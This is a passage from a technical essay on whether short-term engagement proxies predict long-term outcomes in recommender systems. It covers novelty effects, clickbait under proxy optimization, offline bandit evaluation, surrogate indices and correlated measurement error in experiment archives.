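However, the 63-day average includes the first 14 days, which make up 22% of it. If an arm raised viewing by 1% for two weeks and then lowered it by 0.2% for the other seven, the average effect would still be about +0.07%. The comparison would count the effect as positive at both dates, even though the arm had been reducing viewing since the third week. Netflix would have had to compare the first two weeks with the later weeks alone to detect that reversal.

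The Netflix comparison and Microsoft's search for significant effects that changed direction also compare one measure at two dates. Neither directly shows what happens when a system raises one measure to try to improve another, such as clicks to improve retention. The Bing bug raised queries and revenue while making the service worse, and YouTube's views fell in 2012 while retention eventually rose. A company could find that two-week watch time almost always agrees with two-month watch time and still be wrong to train on clicks.

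### Effects that grow or shrink

An effect can keep its sign and still change enough to alter a decision. Pinterest tested badges, the small markers on an app's icon that show something is new. Soon after the test began, daily active users were up 7%, but the effect later fell to 2.5%. The workshop participants considered such *novelty effects* common, though they disagreed about how often these would change a decision. One platform ignores the first few days of data.

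Effects can also grow over time. In Pandora's 21-month advertising experiment, some effects of changing the number of ads were more than twice as large after one year as after two months. Google also found that the effects of mobile ads on users continued to grow after many weeks. This can bias a short test in favour of more ads, because the revenue arrives immediately and users take longer to respond. Suppose extra ads raise revenue per listening hour by 3% but reduce listening hours by 2% after two months and by 4% after a year. Total revenue would be up 0.9% at two months but down 1.1% at a year.

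Measures of retention are especially slow to settle. Participants at the workshop reported that, on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If it approaches that size exponentially, a one-week test will measure about 15% of the final effect and a two-week test about 28%. Subscriptions add another delay. If members renew every 30 days and their renewal dates are evenly spread, fewer than half will come up for renewal during a two-week test.

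For a company deciding whether to launch one change, the sign of the effect may be all that matters. A recommender has to choose among many items, so the relative size of their effects matters too. Suppose one change raises daily use by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later, while another raises it by a steady 4%. A short test would correctly show that both raise use, but it would rank the wrong one first. Similarly, all three podcast shows in the earlier example added listening days, but ranking them by first listens reversed their order. So even if short-term signals rarely get the sign wrong, they could often get the ranking wrong, and neither the Netflix study nor the workshop measured how often that happens.

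### Which effects get measured

The published reversals are not a random sample. The workshop participants thought that the public literature overrepresents them because they make more interesting stories than tests in which the second month resembled the first. Companies may also have a reason to publish particular cases. YouTube's post argues that responsible recommendations are good for business and supports this with a demotion that raised watch time. The company would have been less likely to publish an example in which watch time fell permanently.

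We don't know how often short-term results later reverse, because nobody has published how many tests ran long enough to reveal a reversal. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and some run more than 100,000, but companies end most tests within about two weeks. Those tests would miss a reversal that appeared in the third month, so the small number of known reversals doesn't show that they are rare.

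The evidence that reversals are rare also has gaps, because teams usually stop a test early if its effect is very large in either direction, and they are especially quick to end one that looks bad. The evidence therefore leaves out changes that start badly but would have ended well. YouTube's demotion had lowered watch time after three weeks, and Facebook's cut in notifications had lowered time spent. Under an ordinary two-week rule, both companies would have dropped the change and recorded the experiment as a failure that the early data had correctly identified.

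About 79% of the two-month results in the Netflix study were not statistically significant, so many of those arms could also have had small effects that changed sign undetected. Small effects matter to a company that launches hundreds of changes a year. Expert judgment may fill some of the gap, since the workshop participants had seen many unpublished results, but those results had passed through the same filters. Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time is scarce.

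More long experiments would help, especially if companies chose them before seeing the early results. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a report by an expert working group, proposes that platforms exempt some users from design changes for 12 months or more and publish the aggregate results, with independent audits. This would make it harder to publish only the convenient cases. Because such a group usually misses many changes at once, the results would show whether a year of launches had helped overall, but not which launches had early effects that later reversed.

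### When an algorithm does the searching

The evidence that short-term signals rarely mislead comes mostly from tests of changes that engineers proposed because they seemed likely to help users. A recommender trained on a proxy instead scores every available item and shows the ones with the highest scores. If even a few items score high for bad reasons, the recommender will show them.

Suppose, in the example of the 200 items, that 99% of the catalogue is ordinary items, for which the proxy has a correlation of 0.6 with long-term value, as before. The other 1% is clickbait, with a proxy score of 4 and a true value of −2, both in standard deviations. The correlation across the whole catalogue is still about 0.47, and a team that tested items at random would meet clickbait about once in a hundred tests. A recommender that always chose the highest proxy score would do much worse, because it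 would choose clickbait far more often.

| Items searched | Chance of choosing clickbait | Average gain without clickbait in the catalogue | Average gain with 1% clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 39% | 1.35 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 87% | 1.65 | −1.51 |

If the proxy's only flaw is that it tracks the long-term outcome loosely, searching more items increases the gain. If the catalogue also contains a little clickbait, searching more items turns the gain into a loss, because a larger set is more likely to include a clickbait item with a higher proxy score than any other item. A proxy can therefore be right about nearly every item but wrong about the one the recommender chooses. The numbers in this example are invented, and a real system could limit the damage by capping scores or penalizing clickbait.

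Facebook's experience gives some support to this picture. An internal analysis from 2020 used surveys that asked people whether posts were good for the world and whether they were bad for it. Posts with very high reach, especially those in the top 1–2%, did worse than average on both questions. In 2021 and 2022, 60–80% of the posts on Facebook's published lists of its 20 most viewed posts failed basic quality checks, for example because an anonymous account had copied the material from elsewhere. Neither result shows whether people kept using Facebook, but the clickbait holdout suggests that some kinds of low quality eventually reduce use.

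The posts users see don't reliably show how quality relates to engagement, because the ranking has already filtered them. If a platform penalizes low-quality posts, only the most engaging of them will reach users. The low-quality posts that users see may then be more engaging than the high-quality ones, even if quality and engagement are unrelated across all posts. Cunningham raises this problem about one of the leaked Facebook analyses.

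There is also good evidence that ranking by engagement can serve a platform's long-term goals. Facebook and Instagram gave some users mostly chronological feeds in 2020, and over the next three months these users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Cunningham puts the usual long-term advantage of engagement-ranked feeds at 1–9% more daily active users. These results would be unlikely if most of what the rankings promoted drove people away. But the engagement-ranked feeds in these experiments also used penalties for low quality and other corrections, often hundreds of them. The experiments therefore show that engagement ranking with corrections retains more users than a chronological feed, but not that it would do so without them. Facebook's two-year holdout suggests that at least some of the advantage depends on the corrections.

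People can exploit a proxy too, once their targets depend on it. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds a strong link between engagement on days 7 and 60. A team with a day-7 target could send everyone a notification that day, which would raise day-7 engagement without creating the interest that used to link it to day-60 engagement. Netflix limits this risk by matching proxies to the tests they will judge. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), its researchers compared the long-term returns of launch rules on 123 past tests chosen for their similarity to future ones. The results would be a less reliable guide to future tests if teams started designing changes to raise the new proxy.

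Horwitz, who wrote *Broken Code*, had more than 20,000 pages of internal Facebook documents. He told Hendrix (2023) that a data scientist on the team responsible for increasing friend connections discovered that half of all friending activity came from people who sent more than 100 requests a day. The team had been building tools that encouraged the heaviest senders to send even more, because this was easier than persuading ordinary users to make more friends.

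Horwitz also reported that in late 2019 Facebook introduced automatic checks for whether experiments intended to increase growth also increased hate speech. The company realized that six months of growth work had been undoing its efforts to reduce harmful content through ranking. Until then, the teams had been choosing changes by their effect on growth, without an automatic check for their effect on hate speech.

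## Testing a proxy before training on it

A team can use data it already has to rule out many bad proxies before training a recommender on them. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of checks for this. The researchers work at Thumbtack, an online marketplace for local services, and applied the checks to a system that chooses which push notification to send each user. The system is a *contextual bandit*, which means that it uses information about the user to choose an arm, in this case a message. The long-term outcome is a *conversion*, such as a purchase or a booking, within 30 days.

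For these checks, the team needs a log from a period when the system picked messages at random, so that users who received different messages were otherwise alike on average. A good proxy has to rank the messages in roughly the right order and arrive often enough for the bandit to learn from it. The team also has to check whether personalized messages would beat one message for everyone, and whether its estimates are precise enough to support any of these conclusions. If the proxy passes, the team still needs to test it on live users.

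### Whether the proxy ranks the arms correctly

A bandit chooses between arms, so the arms with the highest average proxy should also have the best average long-term outcome. A correlation across users can't confirm this, as the earlier example of sensational headlines showed. Lee and colleagues simulated the problem with five messages whose conversion rates ranged from 10% to 30%. The proxy was the conversion plus noise and a boost that was larger for messages with lower conversion rates. This table uses invented boosts to show how such a proxy works.

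| Message | Conversion rate | Boost | Average proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| B | 15% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| C | 20% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| D | 25% | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| E | 30% | 0.00 | 0.30 |

Among users who received the same message, those who convert score one point higher on the proxy than those who don't, while the boosts differ between messages by at most 0.4. Conversion therefore accounts for most of the variation between users, and without noise the correlation between proxy and conversion across users would be about 0.94. Yet ranking the messages by their average proxy gives the reverse of their true order.

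In the simulation, the rank correlation was +0.77 across users and −1.0 across arms. (A rank correlation is +1 if two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.) Maximizing the proxy meant always sending the worst message, which produced 50% fewer conversions than choosing at random and 67% fewer than the best message. When the better messages got the larger boosts, the correlation across users barely changed, at +0.80, but the correlation across arms became +1.0.

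Engineers can create the same problem by accident. Lee and colleagues took a public dataset of forest plots with seven types of tree cover and treated each type as an arm. Choosing an arm meant guessing that type, the outcome was whether the guess was right, and the proxy was a classifier's confidence in that type. When some types are rare, engineers often give them extra weight in training so that the classifier doesn't neglect them. Always guessing the most common type was right about 49% of the time. Choosing the type with the highest confidence was right about 73% of the time without extra weight, 36% with moderate reweighting, and 8% with the heaviest reweighting, which is worse than guessing at random.

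The correlation across arms fell to −0.82 at the heaviest reweighting, which would have been a clear warning. But at the moderate setting it was still +0.21, even though the proxy already did worse than a single fixed guess. Lee and colleagues recommend stopping if the correlation is clearly negative and otherwise running further tests, so a proxy like this one would have passed the first check.

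The sign isn't enough because a proxy can be right about most items and wrong about the one it puts first, as in the earlier clickbait example. A proxy that ranks ten items correctly, except that it puts the worst one first, still has a rank correlation of about +0.45 with the outcome. A team should therefore also check how the proxy's top-ranked arm does on the long-term outcome.

### How quickly a bandit can learn from it

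A proxy can rank every arm correctly but appear too rarely to be very useful. Lee and colleagues simulated two rewards that favoured the same message for each user. The bandit observed one reward after every event and the other after only 10% of events. When they trained on the whole log, both rewards led to the same policy (the rule for choosing each user's message), so an offline estimate of the policy's value showed no difference between the rewards.

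The log was large enough for both the dense and the sparse reward. It had 120,000 events, five types of user and five messages. A user had a 40% chance of converting after the message that suited their type and a 15% chance after any other. It takes about 50 observations of each message to tell those rates apart reliably. With 70% of the log used for training, even the sparse reward provides about 340 observations for each combination of user type and message. But after its first 1,000 recommendations, a new bandit would have an average of 40 observations per combination with the dense reward and only four with the sparse one.

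To measure this difference, the researchers *replayed* the log. In a replay, the bandit starts with no data and goes through the logged events in order, choosing a message each time. If its choice matches the message the user received, it receives the reward and updates its estimates. Otherwise it skips the event. The bandit with the dense reward did much better early on. Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with simulated data from the Open Bandit Pipeline, a public software package. After 18,000 events, the bandit with the dense reward had achieved about 76% of the possible improvement over random choice, compared with 39% for the other bandit.

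In both comparisons, the two rewards had the same best arm, so the results don't show how much accuracy a team should give up for a denser signal. If a dense reward ranks the arms wrongly, as first listens did with the three podcasts, the bandit will settle on the wrong arm sooner. The researchers therefore check each reward's ranking first, then prefer the denser reward among those that pass.

A replay is also only one run of a random process. Praharaj, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* that running the same bandit twice on the same population typically gives different results. They also note that the usual methods for evaluating a policy on old data assume a fixed policy, not one that changes as it learns. They instead use the log to build a simulator, run the bandit in it many times, and widen the confidence interval to allow for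 errors in the simulator. Lee and colleagues don't do this, and rely only on the shape and order of the learning curves.

### Whether personalization is worth it

A contextual bandit costs more to build and maintain than a rule that sends everyone the same message. Before committing to one, a team can compare it with the best single message and with a simpler bandit that ignores information about users.

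In the simulation with five types of user, each message suits one fifth of the users, so its average conversion rate is 20% (a fifth of 40% plus four fifths of 15%). No single message can beat 20%, while a contextual bandit can reach 40%. A standard test for differences between the messages' averages found none, with a *p*-value of 0.75. The averages were in fact equal, but a team could easily have concluded that the choice of message didn't matter.

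The opposite mistake is to credit personalization with gains that have another source. Lee and colleagues ran another simulation with five messages whose conversion rates ranged from 17% to 23% and were the same for every user. The contextual policy reached about 22.3%, a relative gain of 11.6% over the 20% expected from choosing at random. That gain came from learning to avoid the weaker messages, and sending everyone the best one would have done slightly better.

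A team may not know which message is best. In 31% of the simulated runs, the message that did best in the training data was not the best in the later data. A policy that spreads users over several messages loses less from this mistake, so it can beat a single message even if all users have the same tastes. The paper calls this benefit *robustness*. It may be worth having, but a bandit that ignores user information might be a simpler way to get it.

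To separate the two benefits, they estimate how much the best possible personalized policy would gain over the best single message. The estimated gain ranged from 72% with three messages to 143% with 20 when users differed, and from −5.9% to −0.1% when they didn't. These figures depend on the estimation method. A simpler method that relied entirely on a model's predictions estimated a gain of up to 32% from personalization when the true gain was zero.

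### How far to trust an offline estimate

*Off-policy estimation* means using data collected under one policy to estimate how another would have performed. The simplest method keeps only the users who received the message the new policy would have chosen for them, and averages their outcomes. If the original policy chose at random among *K* messages, about 1/*K* of the users will match.

This leaves much less data than the full log contains. With 100,000 users and five messages, about 20,000 users match. If 2% of them convert, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.19 percentage points either way, or nearly 10% of the conversion rate. A policy that raised conversions by 5% would be hard to distinguish from one that had no effect. With 80 items to choose from, only 1,250 users would match and the interval would be four times as wide.

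Logs from a normal recommender are harder to use, because the system didn't choose every item with the same probability. To correct for this, analysts weight each match by one divided by the old system's probability of making that choice. If the old system had a 2% chance of sending the message, one matched user counts as 50. A few such users can dominate the result. Analysts measure this with the *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For example, 100 matches with a weight of 5 and ten with a weight of 50 count as only about 36 equally weighted matches.

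The weights also have to be right. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) compared several methods on five datasets, using logs in which the probability of each choice was known. The weighted estimates failed in 6.3% of the settings with the known probabilities and in 37–63% when the probabilities had to be estimated from the data, the largest deterioration in the benchmark. A platform can avoid this problem by recording the probability of each choice when it makes the choice.

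The *direct method* trains a model to predict the outcome of any message for any user, then averages the predictions for the messages that the new policy would send. Because it doesn't require matching, it uses every user and its confidence intervals are narrow, but they don't account for errors in the model. On the forest data, Lee and colleagues used it to obtain an interval of 67.9% to 68.8% for a policy whose true accuracy was 72.9%. The intervals from methods that used matching were about six times as wide and contained the true value.

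They report a similar failure on about 10,000 real impressions from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site, where the direct method's interval for the click rate was 0.438% to 0.474% and the true rate was 0.420%. This is weaker evidence. If the true rate comes from a sample of the same size, it is based on about 42 clicks, and its margin of error would cover the direct method's whole interval. The matching methods' intervals contained the true rate, but they were about 0.8 percentage points wide, roughly twice the click rate, which is too wide to guide a decision.

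Lee and colleagues prefer a *doubly robust* estimate, which starts with the model's predictions and corrects them using the matched users. Suppose the model predicts an average conversion rate of 3.0% for the new policy. Among matched users, it predicted 3.1%, but only 2.6% converted. The model's prediction was 0.5 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 2.5%. With a large enough sample, the result is accurate if either the model or the matching probabilities are right.

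To calculate the interval, a team usually draws many random resamples from the log and recomputes the estimate for each. The middle 95% of these estimates form a reasonable interval. It is a mistake to use the margin of error of their average instead, because that margin shrinks as the team draws more resamples, even though the resamples add no new users. With 1,000 resamples, the interval would be about 32 times too narrow, and almost any policy could look like a significant improvement.

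### A backwards reward in a real system

When Lee and colleagues applied their checks to real push notifications, the ranking check was the most useful. The existing bandit learned from a signal measured on the day the message was sent. Users with a higher signal were more likely to convert, but across the five messages the signal's rank correlation with 30-day conversions was about −0.8, so the bandit was favouring the messages that converted worst. Measuring the signal over a longer period made the correlation positive.

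Five arms are too few to prove that a reward is backwards. There are 120 ways to order five messages, and eight of them have a rank correlation of −0.8 or lower with any given order. An unrelated proxy would therefore score −0.8 or lower 6.7% of the time by chance, and would score at least 0.8 in either direction 13.3% of the time. A team that checked four unrelated proxies would have about a 24% chance of finding at least one at −0.8 or lower. The researchers call the result directional and report a wide confidence interval.

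The evidence was still a reasonable basis for replacing the reward. The team had other candidates that ranked the messages in a better order, so there was little risk in dropping one that was probably misleading. But the log didn't show that any replacement would increase conversions, because no candidate reward beat the existing policy when the intervals were calculated correctly.

The team then ran a new test with five messages, using the reward that its checks had favoured. The system sent random messages to 10% of users so the team could replay other rewards on fresh data. A one-day reward would have promoted messages that ranked in the middle or near the bottom on conversions after 25 days, much as the earlier analysis had suggested. Adding a measure of app sessions to the reward roughly tripled the share of users who produced any signal but didn't change the resulting policy.

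The new test produced no detectable improvement in the overall business result. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the messages performing almost identically among the users who accounted for most conversions. A bandit can't improve results by choosing between messages that work equally well, whatever reward it learns from. In the one group of users for whom the messages clearly differed in performance, the trained policy did 43% better than random choice, but the researchers label this finding exploratory.

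If the messages were nearly tied, their order after 25 days was also largely noise, so the apparent reversal of the one-day reward's ranking adds little to the original evidence. The test also didn't compare users assigned to a bandit trained on the old reward with users assigned to one trained on the new reward, so it can't show whether changing the reward helped.

### Checking a proxy against past experiments

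A company with an archive of experiments can compare proxies and outcomes across many more than five arms. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a software package that Meta uses for this. The package flags comparisons across fewer than five experiments or other distinct settings as unreliable, and its estimates are typically stable with about ten or more.

In one application, Meta wanted to predict a payment outcome that takes more than 60 days to observe. A model's predictions for individual users were too noisy to pass the package's tests of precision. However, across 27 versions tested in 22 experiments, the predicted effects accounted for 82% of the variation in the actual effects, and 23 of the 27 had the right sign. If each sign were an independent coin toss, 23 or more matches would occur about once in 6,400 tries. Meta altered the published figures slightly for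 confidentiality. These results are the reverse of those for the simulated messages, where the correlation was good across users but terrible across arms. Meta now uses the proxy to judge the direction of an effect but not its size.

Correlations across users can still help a team draw up a shortlist. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) compared 69 candidate proxies across 262 experiments at Zalando, an online fashion retailer. When a proxy correlated more strongly with profit across customers, the experiments' effects on it also tended to correlate more strongly with their effects on profit. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.65. However, most of the candidates were combinations of the same 14 metrics, and among those 14 alone the correlation was 0.50 and not statistically significant. A few experiments also provided so much of the information that, for the typical candidate,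 the 262 experiments were equivalent to only about ten equally informative ones.

If one group in an experiment happens to include more keen shoppers, both its clicks and its profit will be higher, even if the change being tested does nothing. Across many experiments, these chance differences make clicks look like a good proxy for profit. Provenzano therefore split the customers in each experiment into two random halves, then measured the effect on the proxy in one half and on profit in the other. Chance differences in one half are unrelated to those in the other, so any remaining agreement should come from real effects.

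The same trap weakens the evidence for another scoring method, which Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, tested on public data. PROXIMA gives each proxy a score between 0 and 1:

Score = 0.6 × correlation + 0.2 × direction + 0.2 × consistency

The correlation compares the proxy's effects with the long-term effects across experiments and is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Direction is the share of experiments in which the two effects have the same sign. Consistency is the share of user groups in which the proxy's effect has the same sign as the overall long-term effect. An accurate proxy can therefore score lower on consistency when a change affects groups differently. For example, if a change helps most users but drives away the heaviest ones, a proxy that correctly falls among heavy users counts as inconsistent.

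Amudala simulated 50 experiments using a dataset of about 14 million records published by the advertising company Criteo, and 30 using KuaiRec, a dataset of 7,176 users of a short-video app. The best proxies scored 0.80 on Criteo and 0.62 on KuaiRec. Launching a change whenever the proxy rose led to the same decision as using the long-term outcome in all 50 Criteo experiments and 29 of the 30 KuaiRec experiments.

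A rule that launched everything would have matched just as often, because the long-term effect was positive in all but one of the 80 experiments. The worst proxy, a measure of how often videos stalled, matched none of the Criteo decisions, but only because the rule treated more stalling as good. With its sign reversed, it would have matched them all. Ranking the proxies by correlation alone also selected the same top proxy on both datasets.

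The Criteo experiments couldn't have tested much more than this, because they were random slices of a single advertising trial. Every slice had the same treatment, so most of the differences between their measured effects came from which users happened to be in them. Sigerson and colleagues note that if two metrics are correlated across users, the measured effects on them will be strongly correlated even when analysts shuffle the treatment labels at random, which removes any real effect. PROXIMA's correlation score on Criteo could therefore be high for a proxy that is useless for telling good changes from bad ones. The simulations show how to calculate the score, but testing whether it identifies good proxies would take an archive of different changes, including some that did harm.

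Even a good archive of past experiments may not cover the next change. Experts at a workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues generally agreed that a proxy works well only across similar experiments, so one that did well in notification tests could badly mislead a team changing its ranking.

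## Combining early signals into a surrogate index

A platform that can't find one reliable proxy can combine several early signals into a forecast of the long-term outcome, called a *surrogate index*. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, define it as the average long-term outcome among people with the same early signals and the same background:

Index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

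Y is the long-term outcome, S is the set of early signals, and X is what the platform knew about the user beforehand. E means "average", and the vertical bar means "among users with".

A team fits this model to past users whose outcomes are complete. It then computes the index for everyone in a new A/B test and compares the two groups' averages. Suppose that, among a podcast app's past users, each extra day of listening in the first week predicts 3 more active days over 60 days, and each extra show followed predicts 1.5 more. A new recommender adds an average of 0.10 first-week listening days and 0.04 followed shows per user. The predicted effect is 3 × 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.04 = 0.36 more active days per user.

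Using several signals can reduce the error when one of them is misleading. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser that predicts purchases from clicks, using data on informative ads. A clickbait ad would get many clicks, so the forecast of purchases would be too high. If the index also included time spent on the seller's website, the forecast would be lower, because people who click on clickbait tend to leave quickly.

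### What the index assumes

The forecast equals the true effect only under three assumptions. *Unconfoundedness* means that nothing hidden influences both which version users get and how they would behave with each version:

W ⊥ (S(0), S(1), Y(0), Y(1)) | X

W is 1 for users who get the new version and 0 for the others. S(1) and Y(1) are a user's signals and outcome with the new version, and S(0) and Y(0) are the user's signals and outcome without it. Random assignment guarantees that W ⊥ (S(0), S(1), Y(0), Y(1)), where ⊥ means "is independent of".

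*Surrogacy* means that the early signals carry the whole effect. Among users with the same signals and background, knowing who got the new version doesn't help predict the outcome:

W ⊥ Y | S, X

*Comparability* means that the historical relation between signals and outcome still holds in the experiment. If P records whether a user comes from the historical data or the experiment, then:

P ⊥ Y | S, X

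A team usually can't check surrogacy or comparability when it needs the forecast, because the experiment has no long-term outcomes yet and the historical data don't include the new version.

Surrogacy can fail, for example, when an app sends more notifications. Suppose weekly visits rise by 4% as a result. Among past users, 4% more weekly visits went with 1% more active days over two months, so the index predicts +1%. But the notifications also annoy people, which directly reduces active days by 1.5%, for instance because some users delete the app in the second month. The true effect is −0.5%. Adding more users to the test would make the forecast more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

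The team could add a signal of annoyance, such as how many people turn notifications off. If that signal captured 1 point of the 1.5-point harm, the index would predict no effect, which is closer but still too high. The team could also ask how large an effect the signals would have to miss to change its decision. Athey and colleagues show that if the effect bypassing the signals is at most *c* in either direction, the true effect is within about *c* of the forecast. Allowing for 0.5 points around the original 1% forecast would give a range of 0.5% to 1.5%, which misses the true effect. Allowing for 1.5 points would give −0.5% to 2.5%, which includes it but hardly helps with the decision.

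Surrogacy can also fail when the signals carry the whole effect, if something hidden influences both the signals and the outcome. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) shows this with two equations, which can be illustrated with free time. Suppose users make one click per free hour, and their active days equal their clicks plus their free hours. A past user with five clicks has five free hours and ten active days, so an index fitted to past users predicts two active days per click. If a new recommender adds one click without adding free time, the user is active on 11 days, but the index predicts 12. The predicted gain is twice the true gain because the two days per click include the effect of free time.

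Once some outcomes have arrived, a team can compare the index with an estimate based on them, but this check can miss serious errors. Chen tried it on data from an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, after hiding some of the outcomes. The index's estimate was off by about 25%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7% of the time. The check detected a problem in 11% of random splits of the data, but it did detect a similar failure in a dataset of about 14 million users.

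### How the index has done in long trials

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme for welfare recipients. A randomized trial in Riverside had already shown that the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. Without using the Riverside result, the researchers trained an index on data from 13,725 people at three other sites.

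With six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, the index predicted an effect of 6.1 points. The measured effect on employment over those quarters was higher, at 11.7 points, because the programme's benefits were large at first and then shrank. The index needed enough early data to predict accurately, and with only one quarter it predicted 1.1 points. Its designers have to choose in advance how much early data to use, whereas a Bayesian filter revises its forecast as new data arrives.

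The index did less well in a wider set of trials. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) compared the index's estimates with the actual results of nine long-running trials in development economics. The estimates tended to be too low, whichever method the researchers used to build the index.

Noise in the signals is one possible cause of low estimates. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, suppose that a change affects the long-term outcome through a hidden state, such as satisfaction, and that each proxy measures this state with some error. If one user clicks more than another, part of the difference is luck, so the regression gives clicks less weight than satisfaction itself would deserve. With *k* equally noisy proxies, the index recovers this share of the true effect:

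Share = *k* × variance of the hidden state ÷ (*k* × variance of the hidden state + variance of the noise)

If each proxy's noise varies as much as satisfaction does, one proxy recovers 50% of the effect, four recover 80% and nine recover 90%. Lal and colleagues recommend methods such as ridge regression, which penalizes large weights and so spreads weight across related signals. In their simulations, these methods did much better than picking the few proxies most strongly correlated with the outcome.

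The formula holds only if the noise in each proxy is independent, so ten ways of counting clicks would help much less than ten different kinds of behaviour. Lal and colleagues also assume that the whole effect passes through the hidden state. Adding signals wouldn't correct the notification forecast if none of them responded to annoyance. More measures of clicking wouldn't correct the free-time example either, because that error would occur even without noise.

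### Learning the weights from past experiments

The free-time error comes from comparing users with one another. A company with enough long experiments can compare experiments instead. Each experiment is a data point made up of its effect on the early signals and its effect on the long-term outcome. A regression across these points estimates how many extra active days came with each extra click that a change caused.

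This approach can account for effects that bypass the signals, if they also occurred in past experiments. Suppose the notifications in earlier tests annoyed users in proportion to the visits they added, so that every 1% gain predicted from user histories was actually a 0.5% loss. The regression would learn to predict the loss. The same weights would be wrong for better search results, which could raise visits without annoying anyone.

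Experts at the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues generally preferred to learn an index from experiments when they could, but the regression needs at least as many long experiments as signals, and many companies have too few. Two companies learned the index from user histories instead. Their participants said that the resulting launch decisions mostly matched those based on true outcomes, even though the index could be biased.

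An index built from user histories can also look more precise than it is. If early signals explain 10% of the variation in the outcome, the standard error of the effect on the index is about 32% of the standard error of the effect on the outcome. The narrower confidence interval doesn't account for the possibility that the assumptions are wrong.

### When noise looks like a relationship

Chance differences between groups are again a problem when comparing experiments, because they can move clicks and active days together even if a change does nothing. Analysts can see this by creating *placebo experiments*, in which they randomly shuffle real users' group assignments and calculate the "effects" as usual. The true effects are zero, but plotting the measured effects on active days against those on clicks shows a clear line. Its slope is the same as the slope across users, which was 3.75 active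 days per weekly click in the earlier example of light, moderate and heavy users.

Statisticians call this *correlated measurement error*. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, show that running more experiments doesn't remove the resulting bias. The slope in an archive of real experiments is a weighted average:

Measured slope = real share × true slope + noise share × slope across users

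The real share is the part of the variation in measured click effects that comes from true differences between the changes, and the noise share is the rest. Suppose each extra click caused by past changes reduced active days by two, as with the sensational headlines. If half of the variation is noise, the measured slope is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 3.75 = +0.9, and following the regression would mean promoting more clickbait. With experiments four times as large, the noise share would fall to 20% and the measured slope would be about −0.9. That has the right sign but is less than half as steep as the true slope.

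Splitting each experiment's users into random halves, as Provenzano did, removes this shared luck. Bibaut and colleagues describe a version that leaves out one user at a time and pairs that user's data with the effect estimated from everyone else, so the calculation never multiplies a user's luck by itself.

A team can also estimate the noise and subtract it. In the example, if the measured click effects have a variance of 1, their measured covariance with the effects on active days is 0.875. Subtracting the 1.875 that comes from noise leaves a covariance of −1. Noise also accounts for 0.5 of the variance, and subtracting it leaves 0.5. Dividing −1 by 0.5 gives the true slope of −2.

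*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) uses a form of shrinkage. It models the true effects in all experiments as draws from one distribution, and each measured effect as a true effect plus noise of known size, so noisier experiments have less influence. This works only if future experiments resemble past ones, and the paper warns that it may not suit a platform whose experiments change a lot over time.

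Provenzano argues that a team choosing a proxy should not always remove the noise. Suppose experiments' true effects on the long-term outcome have a covariance of 1.0 with their true effects on proxy A and 0.8 with those on proxy B. Noise raises the measured covariances to 2.0 and 1.2, so A ranks first by 0.8. A perfect correction shrinks the gap to 0.2 but leaves the uncertainty from the limited number of experiments. With the smaller gap, the team would need about 16 times as many experiments to rank the proxies as reliably as before.

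In simulations based on Zalando's archive, the uncorrected method ranked two proxies correctly 82% of the time, compared with 64% for the most aggressive correction. Adjusting only for the noise in the proxy itself worked best, at 85%. But when Provenzano removed the correlation between the two sources of noise, the uncorrected method fell to 60%. The uncorrected method had done well because proxies closely related to profit across customers also tended to respond to experiments in the same way as profit. With clickbait, the relationship across users is in the wrong direction, so keeping the noise would make the ranking worse.

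The two sides also tested their methods in very different conditions. At Zalando, true effects accounted for only about 10% of the variation in measured effects on profit, compared with at least 97% for the long-term outcome in the simulations by Bibaut and colleagues. Provenzano's results are a good reason not to apply the correction automatically when ranking proxies in a small, noisy archive. But building an index also requires the size of each weight, so the uncorrected slopes would still be a problem.

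### Why the best proxy depends on the size of the test

A small experiment may not be able to measure the proxy that best tracks the long-term outcome. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its *measured* effect and the *true* long-term effect:

Quality = correlation between true effects ÷ √(1 + noise variance ÷ variance of the proxy's true effects)

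The noise variance falls in proportion to the number of users. Here is an invented example:

| Proxy | Correlation between true effects | Noise ratio with 1 million users | Quality with 1 million | Quality with 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Return visits | 0.9 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Clicks are the better proxy in the smaller test and return visits in the larger one. The best weights in an index also depend on the experiment's size, so Tripuraneni and colleagues recalculate them for each size.

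They tested this on 307 A/B tests of an industrial recommender system. On tests they hadn't used to set the weights, their combined proxy was only slightly better than the alternatives. Its quality was 0.30, compared with 0.28 for an earlier way of combining the same three metrics and 0.26 for the best single metric. Under their model, a quality of 0.30 means that the proxy's measured effect has the same sign as the true long-term effect about 60% of the time, and 0.26 means about 58%.

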